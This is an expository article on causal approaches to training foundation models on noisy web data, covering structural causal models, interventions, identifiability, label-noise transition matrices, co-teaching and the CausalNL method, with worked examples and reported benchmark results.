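# Causal approaches to reliable foundation models trained on noisy web data

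## Web data, foundation models and causal graphs

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Much of that data comes from the web, where people post content for purposes other than training models. Some labels are wrong, some captions leave things out, and some features occur together for reasons specific to one website. Causal modelling describes how data came about by specifying which quantities produced which others, and by what mechanism. Researchers who apply it to web data hope to correct errors in the data, identify which features a trained model relies on, and predict where the model will fail.

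### Why foundation models learn from the web

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for systems such as BERT and GPT-3, which process text, and CLIP, which matches images with their captions. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete and serves as a base for more specific systems. Training begins with a broad stage called pre-training, often followed by fine-tuning, a smaller round of training for a particular task.

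Developers turned to web data largely because of the cost of annotation. Before foundation models, they commonly pre-trained image classifiers on ImageNet, where every picture has a label, and the cost of labelling limited how far they could scale this approach. Self-supervised learning needs no annotators because it derives the training task from the data itself. BERT's developers, for instance, hid words in sentences and trained the model to predict them from the surrounding words, which can be done with text from almost any web page. For an image–text model such as CLIP, the existing caption beside a picture serves as the label. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists self-supervision as one of three features that separate foundation models from their predecessors, along with the breadth of the data and the ease of adapting the model after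 training.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a training set of more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and crawled pages with their captions and alt text, which web authors write to describe images for readers who cannot see them. Anthropic also crawls freely available pages for training. OpenAI added synthetic data and material from partners, and it filtered the crawled pages for quality and safety. Filtering can remove poor pages, but a billion captions are too many for people to check individually.

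Mistakes at this stage affect more models than mistakes in an ordinary model do. Bommasani and colleagues warn that all models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects.

### Web intelligence and the 2026 workshop

Since 2000, "web intelligence" has been an umbrella term for artificial intelligence applied to the web. Its main applications are search, recommendation and social media analysis, all of which increasingly run on foundation models.

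The organisers of *Trustworthy Foundation Models for Web Intelligence*, a half-day workshop at the 2026 ACM Web Conference (WWW 2026), called for papers on problems of fairness, robustness and interpretability that are specific to web-scale data. They wanted to know how causal inference can keep bias in web data from spreading into models and keep models reliable when online conditions change, and they asked for methods that practitioners could use. The organisers had planned to meet in Dubai in April 2026, but the conference moved online and its programme put the workshop on June 30.

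The call describes causal reasoning as the essential framework for trustworthy models, a position that research has not yet established. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, which they label a position paper, and acknowledge that researchers have explored causality much less for foundation models than for traditional machine learning.

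Causal modelling of data is a separate subject from the causal abilities of language models. Researchers can study those abilities by asking a language model questions such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure and assessing its answers. The organisers of *Causality and Large Language Models*, a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar in April 2026, asked whether good answers to such questions come from causal reasoning or from memorised text. In causal modelling of data, researchers themselves specify how the training examples arose, and the model that learns from those examples may be an image classifier that cannot answer causal questions. The two subjects overlap when a researcher asks a language model to suggest a causal graph, a use the seminar also covered.

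### How web data go wrong

Suppose a hobbyist uploads a photograph of a seaplane and tags it "boat". A classifier trained on that tag is trained on a wrong label. Researchers usually summarise such errors with a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that each correct label is recorded as each possible label. Another photograph shows a red sailing boat with a dog on the deck, captioned "Our new boat". The caption is accurate but doesn't mention the dog or the red hull, so it provides no information about either to an image–text model trained on the pair.

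Web data also contains misleading co-occurrences. Most pictures of boats contain water, so a classifier can do well on them without having learned what a boat looks like. *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery* (2023) refers to research in which classifiers used water or sky to recognise boats or planes. Clicks can mislead in a similar way. A person may click the top search result partly because it is at the top, so a search engine that treats the click as evidence of relevance is learning from its own earlier ranking.

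Han (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, divides low-quality training data into noisy data and biased data. Han notes that paid crowd annotation is expensive and uneven, and that rule-based cleaning makes mistakes on complicated material. Part of the difficulty is that the same defect can have different causes. A tag may be wrong because the uploader slipped while entering it, or because they cannot tell a seaplane from a boat. The two errors look identical in the file, but slips can occur on any picture while confusion is concentrated on difficult ones, so a correction that works for one can fail on the other.

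### A causal graph of a photograph

A structural causal model is a way of writing such origins down. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, and each equation produces its variable from that variable's direct causes and a chance term. Take a collection of photographs that each show either a boat or a plane, and four variables: the photographer's location *L* (coast or inland), the subject *S* (boat or plane), the background *B* (water or land) and the recorded label *Y*. A plausible model is

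$$L = U_L, \quad S = f_S(L, U_S), \quad B = f_B(L, U_B), \quad Y = f_Y(S, U_Y)$$

The *U* terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as weather, luck and slips of the finger, and the model takes them to be independent of one another. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) gives the general definition: observed variables, unobserved variables, a function for each observed variable, a list of which variables enter that function, and a probability distribution over the unobserved ones. An arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph:

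background ← location → subject → recorded label

One variable is a direct cause of another if it appears in the other's equation, and it is a cause, direct or indirect, if a chain of arrows leads from it to the other. Location is therefore a cause of the label, through the subject. No chain of arrows leads from background to the label, so background is not a cause of the label, but the two are correlated because location influences both. A common cause like location is called a confounder.

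The arrows that a graph omits are assumptions and deserve as much scrutiny as the ones it includes. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) uses a similar graph for image classification, with a hidden confounder behind background and label, but its arrow into the label starts at the image, on the grounds that the pixels contain everything needed to predict the label. Which version is right depends on who labelled the images. A paid annotator sees only the image and has to label it from the pixels, including the background, whereas an uploader who was there when the photo was taken knows what the subject was.

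The way photographs are collected can also create a correlation, even without a confounder. Suppose that location plays no part and that all four pairings of subject and background are equally common in the world. A scraper keeps every picture of a boat on water or a plane over land, but only 22 percent of the mismatched pictures, perhaps because they rank low in an image search. About 82 percent of the water pictures in the collection will then show boats, compared with 50 percent of water pictures in the world. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when examples enter the data with unequal probability.

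### Observing a background and changing it

This example adds invented numbers to the earlier graph that includes location. Half of the photographs come from the coast, where 90% of subjects are boats and 90% of backgrounds are water. The other half come from inland, where 90% of subjects are planes and 90% of backgrounds are land. For now, every label is correct.

To observe that the background is water is to pick out the photographs in which it happens to be water. Nine tenths of those come from the coast, so the share with the label "boat" is

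$$P(Y=\text{boat} \mid B=\text{water}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

An intervention sets the variable from outside. The notation do(*B* = water) means that somebody makes the background water in every photograph, whatever it would otherwise have been. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) draws the same line between selecting the cases where a variable happens to have a value and setting that value regardless of the usual influences on it. In the model, the intervention replaces the equation for *B* with a constant. In the graph, as *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains, it removes the arrows into *B* and leaves the rest alone. The probabilities change accordingly. Before the intervention the joint distribution is a product of four factors,

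$$P(l, s, b, y) = P(l)\,P(s \mid l)\,P(b \mid l)\,P(y \mid s)$$

and afterwards the factor *P*(*b* | *l*) drops out. A water background now carries no information about where the photographer stood, so the coast accounts for half of the pictures, as it did at the start:

$$P(Y=\text{boat} \mid \text{do}(B=\text{water})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

The two sums differ only in the weight on each location. If one label in ten were wrong at random, the observed figure would fall to about 76 percent and the figure under intervention would stay at 50 percent.

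An intervention of this kind is practical with photographs, because software can edit them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes one such procedure for training classifiers. A mask *m* marks the foreground pixels and splits the image *x* into a subject, *x* ⊙ *m*, and a background, *x* ⊙ (1 − *m*), where ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Pasting a boat onto a runway changes only the background, so the correct label is still "boat". The classifier's prediction will change if it relies on water to identify boats, but should stay the same if it relies on the hull.

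Backgrounds can also change without anybody editing them. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Binkyte and colleagues note that models often perform worse under such a shift. The graph helps identify what has shifted. If the share of photographs from the coast rises from 50 to 80 percent and all else stays the same, the share of boats among the water pictures rises from 82 to about 88 percent. In an archive of seaplanes at anchor and boats in winter storage, most of the water pictures would show planes. The relation between background and label changes in both cases, but the arrow from subject to label can stay the same. Researchers use the term "environment" for a source or setting within which the distribution is stable, such as one website or one country.

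### When the data cannot settle the question

The calculation for do(*B* = water) relied on knowing the whole model. Someone who has scraped photographs from the web has only the photographs. Suppose the collection records backgrounds and labels but not locations, and that a hundred pictures divide like this:

| Background | Label "boat" | Label "plane" |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 41 | 9 |
| Land | 9 | 41 |

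The location model predicts these proportions when the labels are correct, but so does a different mechanism. Suppose an automatic tagger ignores the subject and looks only at the background, writing "boat" on 82 percent of the water pictures and 18 percent of the land pictures. The graph is then background → label. If somebody swapped in water backgrounds before the pictures were labelled, the share of "boat" labels would be 82 percent under the tagger and 50 percent under the location model. Collecting a million more photographs would make the proportions in the table more precise, but it would not help anyone determine which mechanism produced them.

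A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes the same failure of identifiability as in the example, in which two models match on everything observable but give different causal answers. This problem extends beyond the example. *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) shows that a model of two variables with a possible hidden common cause can reproduce any joint distribution of the two. Observation alone therefore cannot determine the effect of one on the other, but an experiment can. Here the experiment would be to swap the backgrounds, send the pictures for labelling again and count the new labels.

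Extra records can sometimes stand in for the experiment. If the collection did include locations, and location were the only confounder, one could compute the share of "boat" labels among water pictures separately for each location and then average over locations in their overall proportions:

$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(B=b)) = \sum_l P(Y \mid B=b, L=l)\,P(L=l)$$

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) gives the general form of this adjustment. It requires no assumption about the shape of the functions *f*, but it needs some photographs with each background at each location. On the invented numbers, the adjustment gives 50 percent if the location model is true and 82 percent if the tagger did the labelling, so the added column makes it possible to distinguish two mechanisms that could not be distinguished from the table alone.

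Scraped pictures often come without such a column, so a researcher has to make an assumption instead. If the researcher assumes that no arrow or chain of arrows leads from background to label, then changing the background doesn't affect the labels, and the share of "boat" labels stays at the table's overall value of 50 percent. But the researcher can't test that assumption with the hundred photographs, because the tagger would have produced the same data.

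## What a corrupted label is, and when the damage can be undone

Suppose an online marketplace lets sellers choose the category of each garment they photograph, and some sellers file shirts as coats. Every photograph has two labels. The clean label *Y* is the correct category, which may not be recorded anywhere. The noisy label *Ỹ* is the category the seller chose (the boat-and-plane model used *Y* for this label). A classifier trained on the sellers' labels learns to predict *Ỹ*, but its developers want it to predict *Y*. Whether they can use the noisy labels to train a classifier that predicts *Y* depends on how the errors arose.

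### The transition matrix and the kinds of noise

The transition matrix *T* has one row for each clean label and one column for each noisy label. Its entries are

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid Y=i)$$

so each row sums to 1 and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, order the indices this way. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, use the opposite order, so it is worth checking the convention before copying a formula. If sellers file 30% of shirts as coats and 10% of coats as shirts (invented numbers), the matrix, with shirts first, is

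$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) sorts noise by what the errors depend on. Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every class has the same error rate and the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. Accidental clicks on a menu of categories produce roughly this kind of noise. Under class-dependent noise, shirts can be mislabeled as coats more often than coats as shirts, as in the matrix above, but every shirt is equally likely to be mislabeled. Formally, *Ỹ* is independent of the image *X* given *Y*.

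Instance-dependent noise drops that restriction. A seller is more likely to misfile a thick overshirt photographed in bad light than a white dress shirt, so each image *x* has its own matrix *T*(*x*), with entries *P*(*Ỹ* = *j* | *Y* = *i*, *X* = *x*). Patrini and colleagues treat class-dependent noise as an approximation to real errors, and expect it to be useful when classes are so similar that non-experts confuse them regardless of the image.

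### Recovering the clean probabilities

Take the matrix above and an image that is a shirt with probability 0.6, perhaps because the photograph cuts off the hem. The label "shirt" can come from a correctly filed shirt or from a misfiled coat:

$$P(\tilde{Y}=\text{shirt} \mid x) = 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

The same sum works for any number of classes. If *p*(*x*) lists the clean class probabilities and *p̃*(*x*) the noisy ones, then

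$$\tilde{p}(x) = T^{\top} p(x)$$

that is, the noisy probabilities are the transpose of *T* times the clean ones.

A classifier that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would give this image 0.46 for "shirt" and predict "coat", although "shirt" is more likely to be correct. Training on more files with the same kind of noise would only make the 0.46 estimate more certain. With these error rates, the noise changes the prediction for every image whose clean probability of being a shirt lies between 0.5 and about 0.67.

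Someone who knows *T* can undo the damage by solving the equation backwards:

$$\frac{0.46 - 0.1}{0.7 - 0.1} = 0.6$$

This works whenever *T* has an inverse. It fails if shirts and coats are equally likely to be labeled "shirt", because the labels then carry no information about the garment. The error rates must also be right. If we estimate that sellers misfile only 20% of shirts, the calculation gives 0.36/0.7, or about 0.51, which is just high enough to predict "shirt". With any estimate below 18%, the prediction goes back to "coat".

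Uniform noise is milder. If sellers misfile 30% of both garments, the noisy probability for the same image is 0.54, and "shirt" still wins. With *K* classes and a total error rate *ε*, the noisy probability of class *i* is

$$\tilde{p}_i(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{K\varepsilon}{K-1}\right) p_i(x)$$

which rises with the clean probability as long as *ε* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten classes the limit is 90% wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with more and more uniform noise, and its accuracy held up until the noise neared that limit and then collapsed. They also prove that even spreading is the only pattern of errors that preserves the best guess whatever the clean probabilities are. If every image has a certain clean label, less will do: for each image, the correct label only has to remain the most likely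 one.

### Training with the matrix

Forward correction, which Patrini and colleagues developed for deep networks, builds *T* into training. The network outputs its estimate of the clean probabilities, the training procedure multiplies them by the transpose of *T*, and the loss compares the result with the noisy label. For an image with noisy label *i*, the usual cross-entropy loss becomes

$$-\log \sum_j T_{ji}\, \hat{p}(Y=j \mid x)$$

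Suppose the network gives 0.6 to "shirt" and 0.4 to "coat" for an image labelled "coat". The ordinary loss is −log 0.4, and the corrected loss is −log 0.54, which is smaller because some images labelled "coat" show shirts. Patrini and colleagues prove that, with the right *T*, the predictor that minimises the corrected loss on noisy labels also minimises the ordinary loss on clean labels. After training, developers use the network's output before it is multiplied by *T*.

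Their alternative, backward correction, multiplies the losses by the inverse of *T*. In the garment example, an image filed as a shirt gets 1.5 times the loss for "shirt" minus 0.5 times the loss for "coat". Averaged over the noise, the corrected loss equals the clean loss, but it can go negative. Forward correction usually did better in the experiments.

Those experiments added errors between similar classes, such as trucks labelled as automobiles in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100 is a similar set with a hundred classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent when 60% of the labels in the affected classes were wrong.

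| Dataset | No correction | Forward, true *T* | Forward, estimated *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

With the true matrix, accuracy came within three points of training on clean labels, even though most labels in those classes were wrong. Using an estimated matrix instead lowered accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and eliminated the benefit on CIFAR-100.

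The artificial errors were designed to depend only on the class, which suits the method. The errors in Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing pictures in 14 classes, are real. Patrini and colleagues computed *T* for this dataset from 50,000 pictures with both clean and noisy labels, and forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. A network trained on only the 50,000 clean labels reached 75.2%, and fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on those labels raised its accuracy to 80.4%. The small gain from *T* may mean that the errors in Clothing1M depend on the picture as well as the class, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

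### Estimating the matrix from anchor points

Developers seldom have 50,000 checked labels. The standard way to estimate *T* without checked labels uses anchor points, which are examples whose class is certain. If an image is a shirt with probability 1, any variation in its label is noise, so the probabilities of its noisy labels (0.7 for "shirt", 0.3 for "coat") are the "shirt" row of *T*.

Patrini and colleagues estimate *T* without knowing beforehand which images are anchor points. They first train a network on the noisy labels with no correction. For each class, they find the image with the highest predicted probability of that noisy label and use its predicted probabilities as that class's row of *T*. Then they train again with the corrected loss. Choosing that image makes sense if, for example, shirts get the label "shirt" more often than coats do, because the image with the highest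 probability of the noisy label "shirt" is then also the one most likely to be a shirt.

Even the image most likely to be a shirt may not be certain enough for an accurate estimate. If its clean probability is 0.9, its noisy probability is 0.64, and the procedure estimates that sellers misfile 36% of shirts when the true figure is 30%. The network's probability for that image also has to be accurate, and de Juan and colleagues point out that one bad estimate can spoil the matrix. Choosing the image with the highest probability makes this worse, because it favours images whose probability the network has overestimated. Patrini and colleagues used the 97th percentile instead in most of their experiments.

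More data helps slowly. The best achievable error for a probability at a single point shrinks, in the worst case, as

$$n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

where *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of features and *α* a measure of how smoothly the probability varies. With *α* = 1 and only ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

De Juan and colleagues use a group of images instead of a single one. For each class, they train a classifier to select at least a fixed share of the images while including as few as possible with other noisy labels. They then run it on held-out data and count the labels of the images it selects. If it selects 1,000 images that are nearly all shirts, and 300 of them are labelled "coat", then about 30% of shirts are mislabelled as coats. Apart from a bias due to any coats selected by mistake, halving the error in this estimate now takes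 only four times as many images. On MNIST and a dataset of letters, the anchor-point method's error levelled off as data grew, while the new method's error kept falling. The new method needs separate classifiers for every class, which is a burden with thousands of classes, and it still assumes class-dependent noise.

### Co-teaching

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) does not use the matrix. It relies on the tendency of deep networks trained on noisy data to fit the easy patterns that most labels share first, and to memorise individual wrong labels later. An example with a low loss early in training therefore probably has a correct label.

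Co-teaching trains two networks from different random starting points. In each small batch of data, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The procedure keeps every example at first, then gradually drops more over the first ten passes through the data, until the share it drops equals the noise rate. With 45% noise and batches of 128, each network eventually trains on about 70 examples per batch. The networks exchange examples because a network that selected its own would keep reinforcing its early mistakes, and networks with different starting points tend to make different mistakes.

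Han and colleagues compared the method on CIFAR-10 with forward correction that used an estimated *T*. In the hardest setting, they moved 45% of each class's labels to the next class. The figures are test accuracy in percent.

| Added noise | No correction | Forward, estimated *T* | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, uniform | 76.25 | 84.55 | 82.32 |
| 50%, uniform | 48.87 | 59.83 | 74.02 |
| 45%, to the next class | 49.50 | 6.61 | 72.62 |

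Forward correction was slightly better under light noise. Its 6.61% accuracy in the last row is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the failure is systematic. This is likely because the correct label is only slightly more common than the wrong one there, at 55% to 45%. A moderate estimation error can swap the two entries, and the correction then turns each class into its neighbour.

Co-teaching uses the noise rate to decide how many examples to drop, and Han and colleagues took that rate as known. On MNIST with 45% of labels moved to the next class, accuracy was 88% when the procedure dropped exactly that share, 67% when it dropped half as many examples, and 98% when it dropped a quarter more.

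Co-teaching also depends on wrong labels being harder to learn than right ones. If sellers list nearly every thick overshirt as a coat, both networks learn this easy pattern early, and the few correct labels have high losses. In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried co-teaching on a two-dimensional toy dataset with 45% instance-dependent noise, and it failed to recover the clean labels.

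Foundation models offer a simpler option. Zhu and colleagues took image features from DINOv2, a model pre-trained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels as if they were clean. They tested it on CIFAR-N, where the wrong labels are mistakes made by human annotators. The classifier beat the leading specialised methods in five of six settings. On the hundred-class version, it scored 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best of those methods. The noisy labels cannot damage the features, and a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise individual errors. However, it will still be wrong wherever the most common noisy label is wrong.

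### Why instance-dependent noise defeats estimation

The image discussed earlier has a noisy probability of 0.46. Even if a developer has so many files that this figure is exact, all of the following explanations fit it when error rates can differ from image to image.

| Clean probability of "shirt" | Errors on images like this one | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers file 54% of the shirts as coats | Shirt |
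| 0.6 | Sellers file 30% of the shirts as coats and 10% of the coats as shirts | Shirt |
| 0.46 | None | Coat |
| 0 | Sellers file 46% of the coats as shirts | Coat |

Under class-dependent noise, all images share one transition matrix, so the anchor points determine it for every image. When each image has its own matrix, an anchor point gives one row of its own matrix and no information about the others. The gap between the number of unknowns and the number of known probabilities grows with the number of classes. In Clothing1M, which has 14 classes, each image has 13 independent noisy probabilities, which would have to determine 13 clean probabilities and 182 independent entries of *T*(*x*).

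Zhu and colleagues show that the noisy labels are compatible with every possible set of clean label probabilities, so *T*(*x*) is not identifiable. If every row of *T*(*x*) equals the noisy probabilities, then multiplying it by any clean probabilities gives the noisy probabilities. The seller would then be assigning labels without regard to the garment, but the files would look exactly as they do now. This limits all learning methods, including those that never estimate *T*. Zhu and colleagues prove that, on images where the most likely noisy label differs from the most likely clean label, no method trained on noisy labels alone can guarantee better results than random guessing without further assumptions.

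### What researchers assume instead

Han's tutorial *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Noisy Web Data* concludes that progress has come mainly on class-dependent noise and that newer work is moving to instance-dependent noise. That work has to relate the transition matrices of different images to one another. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) treats an image's matrix as a weighted mixture of matrices for its parts, such as a collar or a sleeve, and learns the parts' matrices from anchor points. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the closer two images are, the more similar their matrices, citing evidence that people tend to give similar-looking things the same labels.

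Other researchers put an upper bound on the error rate. If sellers misfile at most 40% of any kind of garment, the first and last rows of the table are ruled out, but the middle two remain and give different predictions. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) starts from each image's most probable clean class instead of its clean label. This removes the uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, but someone still has to decide which class is most probable at 0.46. Yao and colleagues' method, CausalNL, places the assumptions in a causal graph of how images and labels arise.

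Yao and colleagues concede that assumptions made directly about the errors are hard to verify from noisy data alone. It is easy to see why. Imagine that the files contain no errors and that the noisy probabilities simply are the clean ones. Every image then has the same matrix, with ones on the diagonal, so the noise is class-dependent, similar images have similar matrices, and the error rate is below any bound. This error-free world fits whatever noisy data anyone collects. The data therefore cannot contradict any of these assumptions, however false they are. (That anchor points exist is a further assumption, and the error-free world need not satisfy it.)

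More labels per image can help. According to *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2022), three independent noisy labels for each example are both necessary and sufficient to identify *T*(*x*) in general. With two classes, fewer labels are not enough because there are three unknowns, the clean probability and two error rates. One label per image gives only one number, the frequency of "shirt", and a pair of labels gives two.

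If three people who err independently label many photographs that look like the one at 0.46, how often they agree can help distinguish between possible error rates. If all the garments are shirts and people mislabel 54% of them, the three labels agree about 25% of the time. They agree about 51% of the time under the 30% and 10% error rates, and always if nobody makes errors. But if all the garments are coats and people mislabel 46% of them, the three labels show the same pattern as in the all-shirts case. Ruling out the all-shirts case therefore requires a further assumption that labels are right more often than wrong.

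A picture on an online marketplace usually has one category label, supplied by one seller. *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* finds that labels from a single annotator are fundamentally insufficient for undoing the damage, even when only occasional images have errors that follow a different pattern from the rest. Labels from three sellers who copied the category from the same catalogue would be no better, because their errors would not be independent.

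The remaining option is to check some of the labels, though even curated test sets contain label errors. Zhu and colleagues had both clean and noisy labels for CIFAR-10N, the ten-class part of CIFAR-N. In the noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that the most likely noisy label was wrong for at most 4% of images. Without the clean labels, they could not have distinguished this mild case from one in which the most likely label was usually wrong.

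## Causal models of how wrong labels arise

When each picture has only one recorded label, we cannot tell from the labels alone which are wrong. Any further evidence has to come from the pictures, which may fall into groups that match the correct categories. Whether to expect such groups depends on how the categories and the pictures came about, so researchers have tried to draw that process as a causal graph.

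### Causal and anticausal data

SVHN is a dataset of digits from street photographs of house numbers. A house gets its number first, then somebody makes a plate, and later a camera photographs it. The arrow runs from the class *Y* to the image *X*. Researchers call such data anticausal, because a classifier has to work backwards from the effect to the cause. The distribution of the images is a mixture with one component for each class:

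$$P(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

If the 5s look more like one another than like the 6s, someone could sort a large pile of digits into ten groups by appearance, without reading any labels. Few plates show a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6, so the boundary between the two classes probably runs through the gap between their groups. The images alone therefore carry information about *P*(*Y* | *X*).

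If a marketplace labels a coat "long" when it measures more than 100 centimetres, the feature produces the label, so the data are causal. The lengths of a million coats do not reveal the threshold, because they would be the same if the site had chosen 90 or 110. *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases this distinction on the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that the way a cause produces its effect carries no information about how the cause is distributed. The principle is an assumption and can fail. For example, if the site had set its threshold at the median length, the distribution of lengths would reveal the threshold exactly.

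### How CausalNL works

CausalNL, the 2021 method of Yao and colleagues, assumes that the data are anticausal. Its graph has four variables: the clean label *Y*, the image *X*, the noisy label *Ỹ*, and a hidden variable *Z* for everything else that shapes the image, such as lighting, viewpoint and font. *Y* and *Z* produce the image, and an annotator then produces the noisy label under the influence of both *X* and *Y*:

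$$P(X,\tilde{Y},Y,Z) = P(Y)\,P(Z)\,P(X \mid Y,Z)\,P(\tilde{Y} \mid Y,X)$$

The last factor is the instance-dependent transition matrix *T*(*x*). Noisy labels alone are consistent with any clean probabilities, because *T*(*x*) can account for the difference. In this factorisation, *Y* also has to help explain the image. Suppose an image has a noisy probability of 0.46 for "shirt" and is surrounded by a large group of images that look like shirts. To treat it as a coat, the model would have to generate a shirt-like image from the class "coat", which a sufficiently restricted image model does badly. Without that restriction, any class could generate any image, and *T*(*x*) would be as undetermined as it is from noisy labels alone.

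CausalNL fits the graph with a variational autoencoder, a kind of model in which encoders compress each example into hidden variables and decoders rebuild the example from them. It has two of each:

- The class encoder, *q*(*Y* | *X*), estimates the clean label from the image. Developers keep this network as the classifier after training.
- The feature encoder, *q*(*Z* | *Y*, *X*), estimates the remaining features from the image and the estimated class.
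- The image decoder, *p*(*X* | *Y*, *Z*), rebuilds the image from the class and the features.
- The label decoder, *p*(*Ỹ* | *Y*, *X*), predicts the noisy label from the class and the rebuilt image.

Training minimises a loss with four terms:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid y,z)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\log p(\tilde{y} \mid y,x)] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y)\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z \mid y,x)\,\|\,p(Z)\big)\big]$$

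The averages run over the encoders' estimates, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is large when the rebuilt image differs from the original, and the second is large when the predicted noisy label differs from the recorded one. The third pulls the class estimates towards a uniform distribution, which discourages overconfident estimates for individual images. The fourth pulls the features towards a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information they can carry. Together the terms form an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the observed image and label.

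The class encoder never receives the recorded label, because new images will not have one. Yao and colleagues justify this simplification by arguing that an image contains enough information to determine its class. This is reasonable for a legible house number, but if a garment's hem lies outside the photograph, the seller's label would be useful evidence of the garment's class.

### Why the clusters need names

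A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, while *Z* has only 25 numbers in these experiments. The image decoder cannot reconstruct the photograph well from *Z* alone, so it helps if *Y* encodes the kind of object. The need to reconstruct the image therefore turns *Y* into a cluster number, but it doesn't determine which cluster is "cat" and which is "dog".

Swapping the names "cat" and "dog" everywhere in the model leaves its loss unchanged. The image decoder then draws cats for "dog" and dogs for "cat", and it rebuilds every picture as well as before. The label decoder can swap its rows too, so it predicts the recorded labels equally well. With ten classes, there are more than 3.6 million ways to assign the names, all with the same loss. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) calls this the usual label permutation ambiguity of mixture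 models, and notes that without structural assumptions, label noise is unidentifiable even when this ambiguity is set aside.

CausalNL matches each cluster to a class using examples whose recorded labels are probably right. It finds these examples by co-teaching. The method trains two copies of the whole model, and each copy's class encoder picks out low-loss examples for the other. Yao and colleagues expect better examples to improve the estimate of *T*(*x*), and a better estimate to improve the choice of examples. On the toy dataset where co-teaching alone failed, CausalNL recovered the clean labels once they restricted *Z* to one dimension.

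Like co-teaching, the naming step works poorly when wrong labels are easy to learn. If sellers list nearly every thick overshirt as a coat, the naming step will label a cluster of overshirts as coats, even if the image model has separated the two cleanly.

### Results on artificial and real noise

Yao and colleagues added instance-dependent noise to CIFAR-10 and compared CausalNL with eight other ways of training. The figures are test accuracy in percent.

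| Noise | No correction | Co-teaching | Best competing method | CausalNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.81 | 80.96 | 81.03 | 81.47 |
| 40% | 62.45 | 73.41 | 73.41 | 77.53 |
| 45% | 51.72 | 71.60 | 71.60 | 78.60 |
| 50% | 39.42 | 45.92 | 50.43 | 77.39 |

At 20% noise, CausalNL is barely more accurate than co-teaching, which it uses as a component. At 50% noise, its accuracy is more than 31 points above co-teaching's and 27 points above the best competitor's. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, CausalNL reaches 32.13%, a lead of about 8 points.

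The most relevant test of CausalNL for web data used Clothing1M. According to *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025), the dataset's labels come from the text around pictures on shopping websites, and an estimated 38% of them are wrong. CausalNL scored 72.24%, against 70.97% for the best competitor and 68.88% with no correction. Its gain over no correction was just over 3 points, compared with about 15 points on CIFAR-10 at a similar noise rate.

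Part of the difference may arise because, for Clothing1M, Yao and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Pre-training helps every method and leaves less for noise correction to add. The artificial tests also matched the method's assumptions better than Clothing1M, whose errors were not designed to fit them. Yao and colleagues note that adding instance-dependent noise to datasets such as CIFAR-10 produces data with the structure of their graph.

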